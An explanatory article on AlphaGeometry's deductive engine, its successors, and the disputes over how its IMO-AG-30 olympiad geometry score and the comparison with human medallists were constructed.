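AR writes each equation as a row of a matrix with one column per variable. The row for two equal angles has +1, −1, −1 and +1 in the columns of the four lines and zeros elsewhere. AR then solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, adding multiples of one equation to another to express some variables in terms of the others. It searches the result for equal variables and for pairs of variables with equal differences, and each match is a fact.

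Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with three equations: a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d, and b − c = c − e. Elimination gives

a = 1.5d − 0.5e, b = d, c = 0.5d + 0.5e.

The new fact, b = d, follows from the first two equations, which make both b and d the average of a and c. For directions, however, these equations give only 2b = 2d modulo 180°, which also allows b and d to differ by 90°. Measuring the drawing can settle which case applies.

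Ratios require one more idea. The equation AB/CD = EF/GH is not linear in the lengths, but taking logarithms turns it into

log AB − log CD − log EF + log GH = 0,

which has the same form as the equation for angles. For sums of lengths, AR uses a variable for the position of each point along each line, so that a length is a difference between two positions. Extra columns for the constants π and 1 let it handle given angles and ratios, such as a right angle or 5:12.

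Linear equations take much less computation to combine than the polynomials in Wu's method. The condition that four points lie on one circle is a polynomial of degree four in coordinates, but a linear equation with four terms in directions. Adding rows also never produces more terms than the matrix has columns, so AR avoids the growth that makes algebraic provers run out of memory.

AR's matrix contains very little geometry. Its variables record the directions of lines but not their positions, so AR alone cannot derive that four points lie on a circle or that two triangles are similar. DD must supply those facts. DD also depends on AR, because DD's own rules for combining angles are limited. Combining two four-line equations that share a line can produce an equation with six lines, which AR can store as another row but DD has no type of fact to represent.

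### A complete proof: the third altitude

The theorem that a triangle's three altitudes meet in one point shows how the two parts work together. In triangle ABC, let E be the point on AC with BE perpendicular to AC, let F be the point on AB with CF perpendicular to AB, and let BE and CF meet at H. The engine has to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC.

It first needs a drawing. One that fits is A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0), C = (4, 0), which gives E = (2, 2), F = (0.4, 1.2) and H = (1, 1). All six points are different, and A, B and C are not on one line.

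DD then finds two circles. Since H is on BE and F is on AB, the angles AEH and AFH are right angles. If angle XPY is a right angle, then P lies on the circle with diameter XY, so A, F, H and E lie on the circle with diameter AH. The angles BEC and BFC are also right angles, so B, C, E and F lie on the circle with diameter BC.

Next, DD applies the inscribed angle theorem, which states that a chord of a circle subtends equal angles at all other points of the circle, if one measures angles modulo 180°. In the first circle, the chord HE subtends equal angles at A and F. The line AE is the same as AC, and FH is the same as CF, so

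d(AH) − d(AC) = d(CF) − d(EF).

In the second circle, the chord CE subtends equal angles at F and B, so

d(CF) − d(EF) = d(BC) − d(BE).

AR turns these two equations, together with the hypothesis that BE is perpendicular to AC, into three rows. The last column counts right angles.

| Source of the row | AH | AC | BC | BE | CF | EF | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle through A, F, H, E | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
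| Circle through B, C, E, F | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| BE perpendicular to AC | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the three rows | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The sum is d(AH) − d(BC) − 90° = 0, so AH is perpendicular to BC.

Each row holds in the drawing, where the directions of AH, AC, BC, BE, CF and EF are 90°, 135°, 0°, 45°, about 161.6° and about 26.6°. The first row, for example, gives 90 − 135 − 161.6 + 26.6 = −180, which is zero modulo 180°.

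A DD program without AR could also prove this theorem, but it would need separate rules for chaining equal angles, regrouping the four lines, and carrying a right angle from one pair of lines to another. Measuring angles modulo 180° also makes the same equations work for obtuse triangles, where H lies outside the triangle. A triangle with a right angle at B needs its own proof, because F and H coincide with B and the two circles no longer have four distinct points each.

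### Alternation and traceback

Longer proofs alternate between DD and AR. If DD finds that AB is parallel to CD, AR gains a row with +1 in the column for AB and −1 in the column for CD. If AR then finds two equal angles, DD may use them to show that two triangles are similar and pass the resulting equal ratios back to AR. Both parts are deterministic, and the loop ends when neither adds a fact. According to Trinh and colleagues, the loop usually takes a few seconds and at most a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

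By the time the engine finishes, it has derived many facts that the proof does not need. It extracts the proof by traceback, which works backward from the conclusion through the facts used to derive it until it reaches the hypotheses.

Traceback looks for a short explanation at each step. If the engine has derived a = b, b = c, c = d and also a = d directly, traceback explains why a equals d by the shortest path through these equalities, which is the single link a = d. For a fact found by AR, it finds which rows of the matrix combine to give that fact. It does this by integer linear programming, giving each row a positive or negative whole-number weight and minimising the total size of the weights. In the altitude proof, each of the three rows has weight 1. The perpendicularity of CF and AB is not one of these rows, but traceback still finds it because both circles depend on it.

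A proof can be longer than necessary even if each step is short. For points on a common line or circle, finding the smallest set of earlier facts needed for a step is computationally hard, so AlphaGeometry uses an approximate method. Some auxiliary points may also be unnecessary. AlphaGeometry checks for these by rerunning the engine with every possible subset of the auxiliary points removed, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of points. AlphaGeometry2 instead tries removing one point at a time.

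Traceback can also reveal that a theorem has an unnecessary hypothesis. In the first problem of the 2004 olympiad, O is the midpoint of BC, and the translated problem is to prove that another point, P, lies on line BC. AlphaGeometry's proof never used the hypothesis that O is the midpoint, so it proved a more general theorem. The original problem also requires a proof that P lies between B and C, which the general theorem does not guarantee.

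The extracted proofs can contain errors. Duan and colleagues found that the ninth step of AlphaGeometry's published proof for the first problem of 2020 assumes that points M, N and E are on one line without having proved it. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25. They suspect a programming mistake caused the error. AlphaGeometry's proofs do not pass through the kernel of a proof assistant, which would have rejected the step.

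### What was new in 2024

Adding AR to DD doubled the score on the 30 olympiad problems, from 7 to 14, without any auxiliary points. The gain was larger when fixed rules supplied auxiliary points, with the score rising from 9 to 18.

DD was already old in 2024, and AR, though new, had predecessors. Philip Todd published a similar elimination method in 2021 for discovering theorems about angles. GeoLogic, a program Miroslav Olšák described in 2020, used Gaussian elimination for both angles and ratios. Trinh and colleagues, who cite both, extended the method to distances and numerical constants, combined it with DD, and added traceback. Olšák later helped develop AlphaGeometry2.

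Gaussian elimination is centuries old, so someone could have built DD+AR years earlier, but nobody had.

### Later engines

Several groups have since rebuilt the engine. Running alone, with no auxiliary points, the newer versions solve only slightly more problems, with one exception.

| Engine alone | Solved, of 30 | Solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | 16 |
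| HAGeo | 15 | not reported |
| TongGeometry | 18 | not reported |

Chervonyi and colleagues made the set of 50 problems by translating all 45 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024 and splitting some into parts. Duan and colleagues developed HAGeo, and Chi Zhang and colleagues described TongGeometry in 2024. The three-problem lead of TongGeometry's engine is hard to explain because, as Duan and colleagues note, its developers had not released the technical details.

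Speed has improved far more than the scores. Chervonyi and colleagues ran the old and new engines on 25 olympiad problems that neither can solve alone, so both had to run to the fixed point. The average time fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4. On the 30 olympiad problems, HAGeo's engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.8 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine.

Part of AlphaGeometry2's speedup came from rewriting the elimination in C++, a faster programming language, and the rest came from better algorithms. In the worst case, the number of steps in the old engine's search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, which is about 26 billion for 20 points. The new engine goes through all triples of points, at most 8,000 for 20 points, and records each triangle's shape in a lookup table. If a shape appears twice, the two triangles are similar.

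The engine finds circles in much the same way. For each segment and each other point, it records the angle the segment subtends at that point. In the altitude example, BC subtends a right angle at E and again at F, so the table contains the same entry twice and B, C, E and F must lie on one circle. The engine compares angles in the simplified form AR calculates, so it detects equal angles even when they come from different lines.

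HAGeo's developers also replaced slow rules with faster equivalents. The engine merges variables already known to be equal before building the matrix, which makes the matrix smaller. It also searches for equal sums instead of equal differences. The two searches are equivalent because a − b = c − d can be rewritten as a + d = c + b, but the order of terms in a sum does not matter, so there are half as many sums to check.

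A faster engine mostly derives the same facts sooner, so speed alone barely changes the scores. It is useful because it lets a prover try many more auxiliary points in the same time.

### Two names for one point

AlphaGeometry's engine assumes that points with different names are in different places, which rules out a common technique. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle ω. It may be hard to prove anything about X directly, because the inscribed angle theorem can't be applied to X until X is known to lie on ω.

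The technique is to define a second point, X′, as an intersection of line a with the circle ω. Because X′ is on the circle, the prover can use inscribed angles to show that it also lies on line b. X and X′ are then on both lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point, so X = X′ and X lies on the circle. Since a line can cross a circle twice, X′ must be the crossing that coincides with X in the drawing.

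AlphaGeometry2 and HAGeo both allow two points with different names to coincide. Once AlphaGeometry2's engine has proved that two points coincide, it can use any fact about one for the other. Chervonyi and colleagues give an example from a hard problem proposed for the 2009 olympiad. In a triangle ABC with incentre I, the centre of the inscribed circle, X and Z are the incentres of the triangles BIC and AIB. AlphaGeometry2 reflected Z in the line BI, gave the resulting point a new name, and then proved that it was X. A language model or some other method, rather than the engine, has to propose the second point.

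### Where the engine stops

The engine can use only relations that its rules and equations can express. According to *Newclid* (2024), which presents a replacement for AlphaGeometry's software, AlphaGeometry could not use the Pythagorean theorem. The equation AB² + BC² = AC² is linear in the squares of the lengths, but AR works with lengths and their logarithms, so the equation does not fit into its matrix.

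AlphaGeometry2's engine lacks several tools that strong contestants know, including inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines; projective geometry, which studies properties that survive a change of perspective; and the radical axis, the line of points from which tangents to two circles have equal length. Chervonyi and colleagues name two olympiad problems that involve such techniques and that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve, Problem 6 from 2018 and Problem 6 from 2023. They note that proofs without these tools should exist in theory, but would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

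Inequalities are a larger gap. Chervonyi and colleagues list several pages of rules that an engine would need to reason about them, but AlphaGeometry2 uses none of these rules. One example is that the longer of two sides of a triangle is opposite the larger angle. Many of the rules concern whether a point is between two others or inside a polygon.

Even with every rule it needs, the engine can only work with the points it has. Suppose the altitude problem includes only the points A, B, C and H, with BH perpendicular to AC and CH perpendicular to AB. The theorem is the same, but E and F are missing, so DD cannot form the two circles. AlphaGeometry's engine fails to prove this version until the language model adds E, the point where line BH meets AC.

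## How the thirty test problems and the human scale were made

AlphaGeometry cannot read English, so someone has to translate each problem into its formal language first. The altitude problem with only the points A, B, C and H becomes this line:

`a b c = triangle a b c; h = on_tline h b a c, on_tline h c a b ? perp a h b c`

The text before the question mark describes the figure, which is any triangle ABC with a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. The text after it gives the goal, that AH is perpendicular to BC. AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 is the number of such goals it proved, so the score's meaning depends on how closely the translations follow the contest problems.

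### Which problems fit the language

Trinh and colleagues built their test set, IMO-AG-30, from the olympiad's geometry problems since 2000. They left out combinatorial geometry, which involves counting or arrangements, and kept the 75% of the remaining problems that they could express in their language. Inequalities were among the problems they could not express. Trieu Trinh, the paper's first author, collected and translated the test problems by hand.

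According to Newclid's documentation page *imo_ag_30*, the 30 items come from 28 contest problems, the latest from 2022. AlphaGeometry's software accepted only one goal per problem, so Trinh split problem 2 of 2002 and problem 1 of 2008 into two items each.

The language also requires that a program can draw the figure one point at a time, placing each new point where at most two lines or circles meet. Problem 3 of 2013 does not meet this requirement. It is given that the centre of the circle through the three points where the escribed circles of a triangle ABC touch its sides lies on the circumcircle of ABC, and the task is to prove that ABC has a right angle. Drawing ABC fixes that centre, which usually isn't on the circumcircle, so a program cannot draw the triangle first and add the condition later.

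Newclid's maintainers suggest that this is why the set lacks problem 1 of 2005, problem 2 of 2007 and problem 3 of 2013. They found no other omitted olympiad geometry problem from those years that seemed to fit the language.

### From contest marks to problems solved

An olympiad proof earns a whole number of marks from 0 to 7, while a program either proves a goal or fails. To put people and programs on one scale, Trinh and colleagues divided contestants' marks by 7, so a mark of 4 counts as 0.57 of a problem. Adding up a group's average fraction on each test problem gives the number of problems the group "solved". Sinha and colleagues report totals of 15.2 for all contestants, 19.3 for bronze medallists, 22.9 for silver medallists and 25.9 for gold medallists. In contest marks, the average gold medallist scored about 6.0 out of 7 per problem and the average contestant about 3.5.

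These totals include marks for incomplete proofs. A contestant with 3 marks on one problem and 4 on another has finished neither, but the scale counts this as one solved problem. If only perfect solutions counted, the human averages would be lower, though nobody can tell by how much from the averages alone.

This scale puts programs at a disadvantage in one way and favours them in another. AlphaGeometry gets nothing for an almost complete proof, for which a contestant might get 5 or 6 marks. But it gets a full point for proving its translated goal, even if the contest problem asked for more. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. The scale can place AlphaGeometry roughly among the medallists, but it is too coarse to separate a score of 25 from one of 25.9.

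Chance alone could produce a larger gap than that. If AlphaGeometry had a 25-in-30 chance of solving each problem of this kind, its score on a new set of 30 would typically vary by about two problems in either direction.

Trinh and colleagues describe the comparison as approximate. For 2000 and 2015, they also asked for marks on the contest's own scale. The United States coach recommended full marks for both problems in each year, which gives 14 out of 42 per year and was enough for a medal. These marks are better evidence than the converted averages, but they cover only four problems.

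### The objections of January 2024

On the day the paper came out, users of the proof assistant Lean began discussing the translations in their community's chat thread *AlphaGeometry* (2024). Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who had read the paper early, called the result impressive but said she would put the score at more like 21 out of 32. She objected to four of the problems that AlphaGeometry had supposedly solved.

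| Problem | What the contest asked for | What AlphaGeometry proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, problem 4 | an "if and only if" statement | one direction |
| 2004, problem 5 | an "if and only if" statement | one direction |
| 2005, problem 5 | that a family of circles has a second common point | that a point named in the translation is on the circles |
| 2008, problem 1 | that six points lie on one circle | one of two parts |

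An "if and only if" statement makes two claims, one in each direction, which often need different arguments. In the 2004 problem, contestants had to prove that the corners of a quadrilateral ABCD lie on one circle if and only if a certain point P is equally far from A and C. AlphaGeometry had to prove only one of the two claims.

The translation of the 2005 problem removed a different part of the work. Contestants had to find the circles' second common point before they could prove anything about it. Such a point is called a witness because producing it proves that something of the required kind exists. Trinh's translation gave AlphaGeometry the witness, so it only had to find the proof.

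The objection about the 2008 problem is weaker. AlphaGeometry got a full point for proving half of the problem, but the half it didn't prove is a separate item in the test set and already counts as one of its five failures.

Macbeth also listed five problems that seemed to belong in the set: the three that Newclid's maintainers noted, problem 3 of 2014 and problem 6 of 2018. She didn't show how she reached 21 out of 32, but subtracting the four disputed problems from 25 gives 21. Counting whole contest problems gives a slightly lower result, 20 out of 33. AlphaGeometry proved every item belonging to 23 of the 28 problems, and removing the other three disputed ones leaves 20. Adding the five omitted problems to the 28 gives 33. The solve rate falls from 83% to between 60% and 66%, depending on the count.

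The omissions seem to come from limits of AlphaGeometry's language rather than an attempt to hide failures. The 2014 problem, for example, assumes that ∠CHS − ∠CSB = 90°, and none of AlphaGeometry's nine kinds of fact can state a difference between two angles. But contestants still have to attempt such problems, so leaving them out affects any claim about olympiad geometry as a whole.

Macbeth also observed that the older provers' scores of 4 to 10 were already better than any AI result previously reported on IMO problems. Part of the paper's contribution was therefore to collect the problems and run existing programs on them with enough computing power.

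### Incentre or excentre

Joseph Myers, a two-time IMO gold medallist, found a subtler loss in problem 2 of 2002. The problem starts with a circle with centre O and diameter BC, and a point A on the circle such that angle AOB is less than 120°. After a few more constructions, the task is to prove that a point J is the incentre of triangle CEF. The 120° limit is necessary because, for larger angles, the same construction makes J an excentre, the centre of one of the escribed circles.

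AlphaGeometry's way of measuring angles cannot separate the two cases. The incentre lies on the line that bisects the angle at E, so the angle from EC to EJ equals the angle from EJ to EF. In terms of directions, this is

2d(EJ) = d(EC) + d(EF), modulo 180°.

Halving both sides leaves two possible directions for EJ, 90° apart, which are the internal and external bisectors of the angle at E. The same happens at F, so J has four possible positions, the incentre and the three excentres. *Newclid* confirms that AlphaGeometry's definitions of the incentre and an excentre produce equivalent facts, and that only the numerical drawing shows which point is intended.

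According to Myers, a contestant who did not use the 120° condition to rule out the excentres could get at most 6 marks, which is 0.86 of a problem on the human scale. The same proof counts as two problems in AlphaGeometry's score, because Trinh had split the problem into one item for each of two bisectors, and AlphaGeometry proved both.

Contestants can also lose marks by ignoring special cases. Myers recalled that in problem 6 of 2023, they could lose marks for failing to prove that six particular points were not all on one circle. AlphaGeometry's written proofs leave such conditions out. In the same thread, Julien Narboux pointed to AlphaGeometry's midpoint rule, which concludes that two lines are parallel without requiring that the two points defining one of them are different.

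### Trinh's reply

Trinh joined the discussion the next day and accepted the point about 2002. The deductive database could not express inequalities, so the translated problem was to prove that J is either the incentre or an excentre. Problem 1 of 2004 similarly lost the requirement that P lies between B and C. Myers had also found definitions in the paper's supplement that made no sense, such as two different points defined as the centre of the same circle. Trinh, who was revising the supplement, explained that a program had generated the English text from the translations and had apparently made mistakes.

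Trinh also argued that the paper's other comparisons were between programs, which were all given the same statements and could only succeed or fail. This argument defends the comparison between AlphaGeometry and DD+AR with fixed rules well, for example, because an easier translation helps both, though not necessarily equally. The argument doesn't justify the comparison with medallists, who had to solve the original problems.

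Trinh said that the human comparison was meant to give an intuitive sense of AlphaGeometry's level, and that a truly fair comparison would have to follow the rules of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a competition for AI systems. Trinh regretted that the press had paid so much attention to the human comparison instead of the table of programs, and called this "our own doing". Google DeepMind (2024) had made the comparison in its announcement, and Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* repeated the human averages.

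Myers suggested two remedies. The IMO could publish its mark schemes, so that developers could grade their programs' proofs as the contest would. Anyone who translates contest problems for a machine should also explain the conventions used and note the choices made for each problem. Genevaux and Frieder addressed the second point in *Position* (2026), arguing that poor documentation of the JGEX language biases how researchers build geometry benchmarks. They also released 78 problems with their original wording.

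Chervonyi and colleagues report that Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee in 2024, directly graded AlphaGeometry2's solution to that year's problem 4 and gave it the full seven points.

### The gap in the 2020 proof

The objections so far concern what AlphaGeometry had to prove. The faulty ninth step that Duan and colleagues found in the proof of problem 1 of 2020 is a flaw in the proof itself. The step starts from two pairs of equal angles:

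∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE.

It effectively concludes from these that ∠OPM = ∠ODE, which would follow if ∠ONM and ∠ONE were equal. Both angles are measured from the line NO, so this step requires M, N and E to be collinear.

The theorem itself is true, and the engine can probably prove it with other auxiliary points. Newclid's *JGEX problems datasets* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the published proof. It replaces the proof's auxiliary points with ones that a language model from the company Harmonic proposed for a different formulation of the problem. But the published score counts proofs that AlphaGeometry found, so 24 is the better figure.

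Duan and colleagues published this correction in December 2025, almost two years after the original paper. By then many papers had repeated the score of 25, including the one on AlphaGeometry2. A contestant whose proof had such a gap would probably have kept some of the marks, but AlphaGeometry loses its only point for the problem.

### How difficult the thirty problems are

The organisers usually arrange each day's three problems in order of difficulty, so problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest and problems 3 and 6 the hardest. Of the 30 test problems, 16 come from the easiest positions, eight from the middle and only six from the hardest. AlphaGeometry solved 15 of the 16 in the easiest positions, seven of the eight in the middle and three of the six in the hardest, counting the faulty proof as solved. This fits Macbeth's summary that it would generally solve an easy geometry problem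 at an olympiad. Three of the five omitted problems on her list come from the hardest positions.

Duan and colleagues also judged the set to be fairly easy, based on ratings from ShuZhiMi, a Chinese platform for olympiad mathematics whose users score problems from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard). The 30 problems averaged 2.85, compared with 3.47 for 409 olympiad-level problems that Duan and colleagues compiled. The ratings are opinions from users of one platform, but they agree with the problems' positions in the contest.

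Human marks also give some indication of which problems were hard for AlphaGeometry. Of the problems it solved, the three with the lowest human scores (problem 6 of 2000, problem 3 of 2015 and problem 6 of 2019) also needed its longest proofs. Where contestants averaged more than 3.5 marks, Trinh and colleagues found almost no relation between the human score and the length of the proof.

### All olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024

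Chervonyi and colleagues' 50-problem set, IMO-AG-50, shows how much the choice of problems matters. The middle column of the table below is the difference between the other two.

| | The 30 items | The other 20 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 7.8 | 27.1 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 11.0 | 33.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 15.0 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 2 | 27 |
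| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | 12 | 42 |

AlphaGeometry is close to the average gold medallist on the original 30 problems, but level with the average bronze medallist on all 50. Most of this drop comes from problems its language cannot express. The language covers 33 of the 50 (66%), and AlphaGeometry solved 27 of those, or 82%, about the same rate as on the original 30. The other 17 should count as failures when measuring how much olympiad geometry the program can do, but they are little evidence of how well it reasons about problems it can express.

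The other 20 problems are harder for people too. Bronze medallists averaged 64% of the available marks on the 30 but only 39% on the rest, and gold medallists averaged 86% and 75%. By choosing problems that fitted the language, Trinh and colleagues therefore ended up with an easier sample of olympiad geometry.

AlphaGeometry2's language can express 44 of the 50 items (88%). The other six involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The language covers linear equations between angles or lengths, problems about finding the value of an angle, and descriptions of how one point moves as another does. It also covers problems whose figures can't be drawn one point at a time. To draw these, the program starts with rough positions for all the points and adjusts them until every condition holds, which worked for 43 of the 44 items.

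AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 items, about one more than the average gold medallist. That lead comes entirely from the original 30, all of which it solved. On the other 20, its score falls between the silver and gold averages. Chervonyi and colleagues also tested it on 30 items made from the hardest geometry problems on the IMO shortlists, the lists of candidates from which each year's exam is chosen. None of these had appeared in the contest, and AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of them.

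### The 231 problems from JGEX

The larger set that Trinh and colleagues used comes from the collection in JGEX. Its problems are mostly easier than those in the olympiad set, but they include some famous hard theorems, such as Morley's. Wu's method solved about 173 problems, DD+AR with fixed rules for auxiliary points solved 213, and AlphaGeometry solved 228.

*Newclid* treats this set as more representative because it is larger. It concludes that the language model matters less than the olympiad results suggest, since AlphaGeometry's lead over fixed rules is much smaller here. But the paper doesn't account for how little room the fixed rules left for improvement. They failed on only 18 of the 231 problems, and AlphaGeometry cut failures by five-sixths, to three. On the olympiad set, it cut failures by just over half, from 12 to five. The gap in percentage points is small mainly because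 most of the 231 problems are too easy to separate the two programs.

The larger set has other weaknesses as a test. *Newclid* notes that nobody has published the procedure for collecting it. Trinh and colleagues found nearly 20 of JGEX's problems, but none of the olympiad problems, among the theorems they had generated to train AlphaGeometry. The overlap arose by chance, since the generator did not use existing problems, but the model may have seen some of the answers.

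### Translation by machine

Language models can now do much of the translation, though not reliably. When Duan and colleagues built their 409-problem set, GPT-4o produced a translation that passed a numerical check for fewer than 20% of the problems. Chervonyi and colleagues did better with Google's Gemini. They gave it several dozen worked examples, asked for five translations of each problem, and had it combine them into one. The result was correct for 33 of the 44 olympiad items that AlphaGeometry2's language can express.

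*NL2AGBench* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on translating 48 of the 231 JGEX problems into AlphaGeometry's language. Given only a description of that language, GPT-5.4 did best, with 75% of its translations running successfully. With 54 worked examples, Gemini 3.1 rose from 62.5% to 83.3% and overtook it. The examples helped most with syntax errors, such as giving a command the wrong number of points. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so current rates are probably higher. But *NL2AGBench* left out problems that took AlphaGeometry too long to run, and translations of hard olympiad problems may fail more often.

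A translation passes this test if AlphaGeometry accepts it and runs without an error or a stall. The test can catch a false statement. In one example, a model described a triangle with a right angle at A and then asked for a proof that the right angle was at B, which made the program freeze. But a true statement that is weaker than the original can pass. All four translations in Macbeth's list ran in AlphaGeometry, so they would have passed.

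## Running the algebraic provers again on olympiad problems

In the AlphaGeometry paper, Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 test problems and Gröbner bases solved 4. Readers in January 2024 had little to compare these scores with, because hardly anyone had tested algebraic provers on olympiad problems.

### The record before 2024

In 2019, researchers were discussing the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI system that could win a gold medal. Commelin (2019), in *geometry problems*, suggested that geometry might be a relatively easy target because Gröbner bases and similar methods already existed. Commelin did not know whether anyone had tested these methods systematically on IMO problems. In the same thread, Miroslav Olšák, GeoLogic's developer, said he had heard that they could solve some IMO problems. Olšák thought this would take large computations, because the IMO jury should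 try to avoid problems that a routine method can solve.

Neither Olšák nor Patrick Massot, another participant, was very interested in algebraic provers. Massot doubted that brute-force computation counts as AI, and Olšák preferred rule-based provers because the algebraic ones cannot generalise to other fields.

Olšák found one earlier test, Peter Novotný's 2004 master's thesis, written in Slovak. Novotný translated 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003 into polynomials by hand and tried to prove them with Gröbner bases. None of the proofs worked at first, but Novotný proved 11 of the 17 after adding non-degeneracy conditions by hand. Elias had the same difficulty with the parallelogram.

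Four of Novotný's problems are also in IMO-AG-30. Novotný proved problem 1 of 2000 and problem 4 of 2003, but not problem 6 of 2000 or problem 2 of 2002. The 2003 proof covered both directions of the "if and only if" statement, while AlphaGeometry had to prove only one.

Novotný's success rate with Gröbner bases was 65%, compared with 13% in the AlphaGeometry paper. The two sets share few problems, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, Novotný used computers 20 years older, which suggests that careful preparation by someone who knows how the method fails can matter more than computing power. Trinh asked for a copy of the thesis in February 2020 and Olšák posted a link the next day, but the AlphaGeometry paper does not cite the thesis.

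Shao, Li and Huang (2016) ran a larger test, on solid geometry, in *Challenging Theorem Provers with Mathematical Olympiad Problems in Solid Geometry*. They took 207 solid-geometry problems from an encyclopedia of problems from contests around the world, and judged 97 suitable for provers that handle only equalities. They tried three algebraic methods, including Gröbner bases and the characteristic set method, which is the general form of Wu's method, and proved 91 of the 97. They also found that some of the contest problems were incorrect without additional conditions. The problems come from many contests over a century, so the 94% success rate is weak evidence of how the provers would do on recent IMO problems, but it shows that they could prove many real contest problems.

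### Fifteen problems on a laptop

Sinha and colleagues tested Wu's method on IMO-AG-30 in April 2024. They rewrote the problems by hand for JGEX, which draws the figure, generates the polynomials and runs the prover. JGEX lacked the constructions needed to state four of the 30 problems, so those count as failures. Sinha and colleagues checked by hand that JGEX had produced the right equations for several of the others.

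Wu's method solved 15 of the remaining 26 problems on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It solved 14 of them in less than five seconds each and the other, problem 4 of 2015, in three minutes. On the remaining 11, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes. Half of the test set therefore did not need the large computations that Olšák expected. The lack of slow successes fits how elimination works, since the polynomials tend either to stay manageable or to grow until they fill the memory.

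Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method and DD+AR in parallel, stopping as soon as either found a proof. The pair solved 21 problems with a limit of five minutes per problem, while DD+AR alone solves 14. Combining Wu's method with the full AlphaGeometry in the same way raised AlphaGeometry's score from 25 to 27.

The two added problems are the second half of problem 1 of 2008, labelled 2008 P1B, and problem 3 of 2021, which asks for a proof that three lines meet at one point. Wu's method solved each in less than five seconds. It needs no auxiliary points, so it can solve a problem even when AlphaGeometry's language model fails to find the right points to add. At the time, Sinha and colleagues knew of no other program that could solve these two problems, but AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry have since solved all 30.

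The paper's title says that the pair of classical methods rivals silver medallists, but the pair's score of 21 is slightly closer to the bronze average of 19.3 than to the silver average of 22.9. The paper also calls the pair the only symbolic baseline above the average contestant's score of 15.2, and puts the pair's lead over all traditional methods at six problems. Both statements leave out the engine with fixed rules for auxiliary points, which had already solved 18 problems in Trinh and colleagues' results table, three fewer than the pair.

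Nobody has reported a score for Wu's method combined with the fixed-rule engine, but the published totals put it between 21 and 25. Fixed rules add four problems to DD+AR's 14. The combined score would be 21 if Wu's method already solves all four, and 25, the same as AlphaGeometry's, if it solves none of them.

### Why the first test found only 10

Wu's method is deterministic, so luck cannot explain why Trinh and colleagues solved 10 problems with it in January and Sinha and colleagues solved 15 in April. Lack of time cannot explain it either, because Trinh and colleagues allowed 48 hours, 576 times the five minutes that Sinha and colleagues allowed. At least four of the 14 problems solved in under five seconds in April must have gone unsolved in January.

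Both teams seem to have used JGEX, though possibly different versions. Trinh and colleagues cite the 2011 paper on JGEX for their implementation of Wu's method. Sinha and colleagues cite that paper too, along with *Open Source Prover in the Attic* (Kovács and Vujic, 2024), which describes an updated version.

Kovács and Vujic report that JGEX has more than 108,000 lines of code, few comments and no full documentation. Its main programmer last changed the original version in July 2018, and the code had to be edited before it would compile with the newest version of Java. They also mention that small bugs remained and that much faster software for Gröbner bases now exists. JGEX's slower software may have held down the Gröbner score of four. The improvements they describe are new translations of the menus, easier installation and a clearer display of DD's proofs. They mention no change to Wu's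 method, so there is little evidence that a newer version accounts for the five extra problems.

Memory could also explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. In the second test, every failure among the 26 translated problems came from running out of memory, so more time would not have helped. Trinh and colleagues do not report how much memory their run had, but the laptop had only 16 GB, and problems that finish in seconds rarely need much.

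The most likely cause is the way each team stated the problems, which strongly affects the size of the polynomials. Suppose a problem involves a triangle ABC and its incentre I. Put A at the origin and B on the horizontal axis, and let I = (p, q) and C = (x, y). Since AI bisects the angle at A,

(p² − q²)y = 2pqx.

If the user draws the triangle first and then constructs I, the unknowns are p and q, and the equation is quadratic. The angle at B gives a similar quadratic. The two equations have four common solutions, the incentre and the three excentres, and the prover has to carry all four through the elimination. If the user instead starts with A, B and I and constructs C, the unknowns are x and y, and both equations are linear with a single common solution. The figure is the same, but the second version is much easier for Wu's method.

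Neither paper identifies which constructions account for its successes, so this example shows only that wording could produce such a difference. In JGEX, the wording also largely determines the coordinates and the order of the variables, because the user builds the figure step by step and each new point adds coordinates.

Two other results also suggest that a prover's success depends on how the problem is stated. Wu's method did much better on the 231 problems from JGEX's own collection, solving 75%. Those problems were already in a form suited to the program, though most are also easier. Ganglmayr and Kovács (2024), in *Using Java Geometry Expert as Guide in the Preparations for Math Contests*, tried JGEX on contest problems and found that getting a step-by-step proof depended on finding a suitable way to state the problem. In one case, JGEX did not find the required property when they drew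 the figure in the most intuitive way. Their examples used DD rather than Wu's method, so they are only indirect evidence.

The prover solved 10 problems in the first test, but it may never have been given some of the others. Four problems had no JGEX version in the second test, and Trinh and colleagues do not say how many they were able to state in JGEX for the first. Genevaux and Frieder criticise gaps in the documentation of Newclid's version of the JGEX language, but a user of the original program could easily miss a construction too.

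The AlphaGeometry paper does not provide the list of the 10 solved problems or the files used to state them, and both would be needed to settle the matter. Sinha and colleagues released their files. According to Bethgelab's *simplegeometry*, the page that hosts them, a user can open a file in JGEX, choose Wu's method from a menu and run it.

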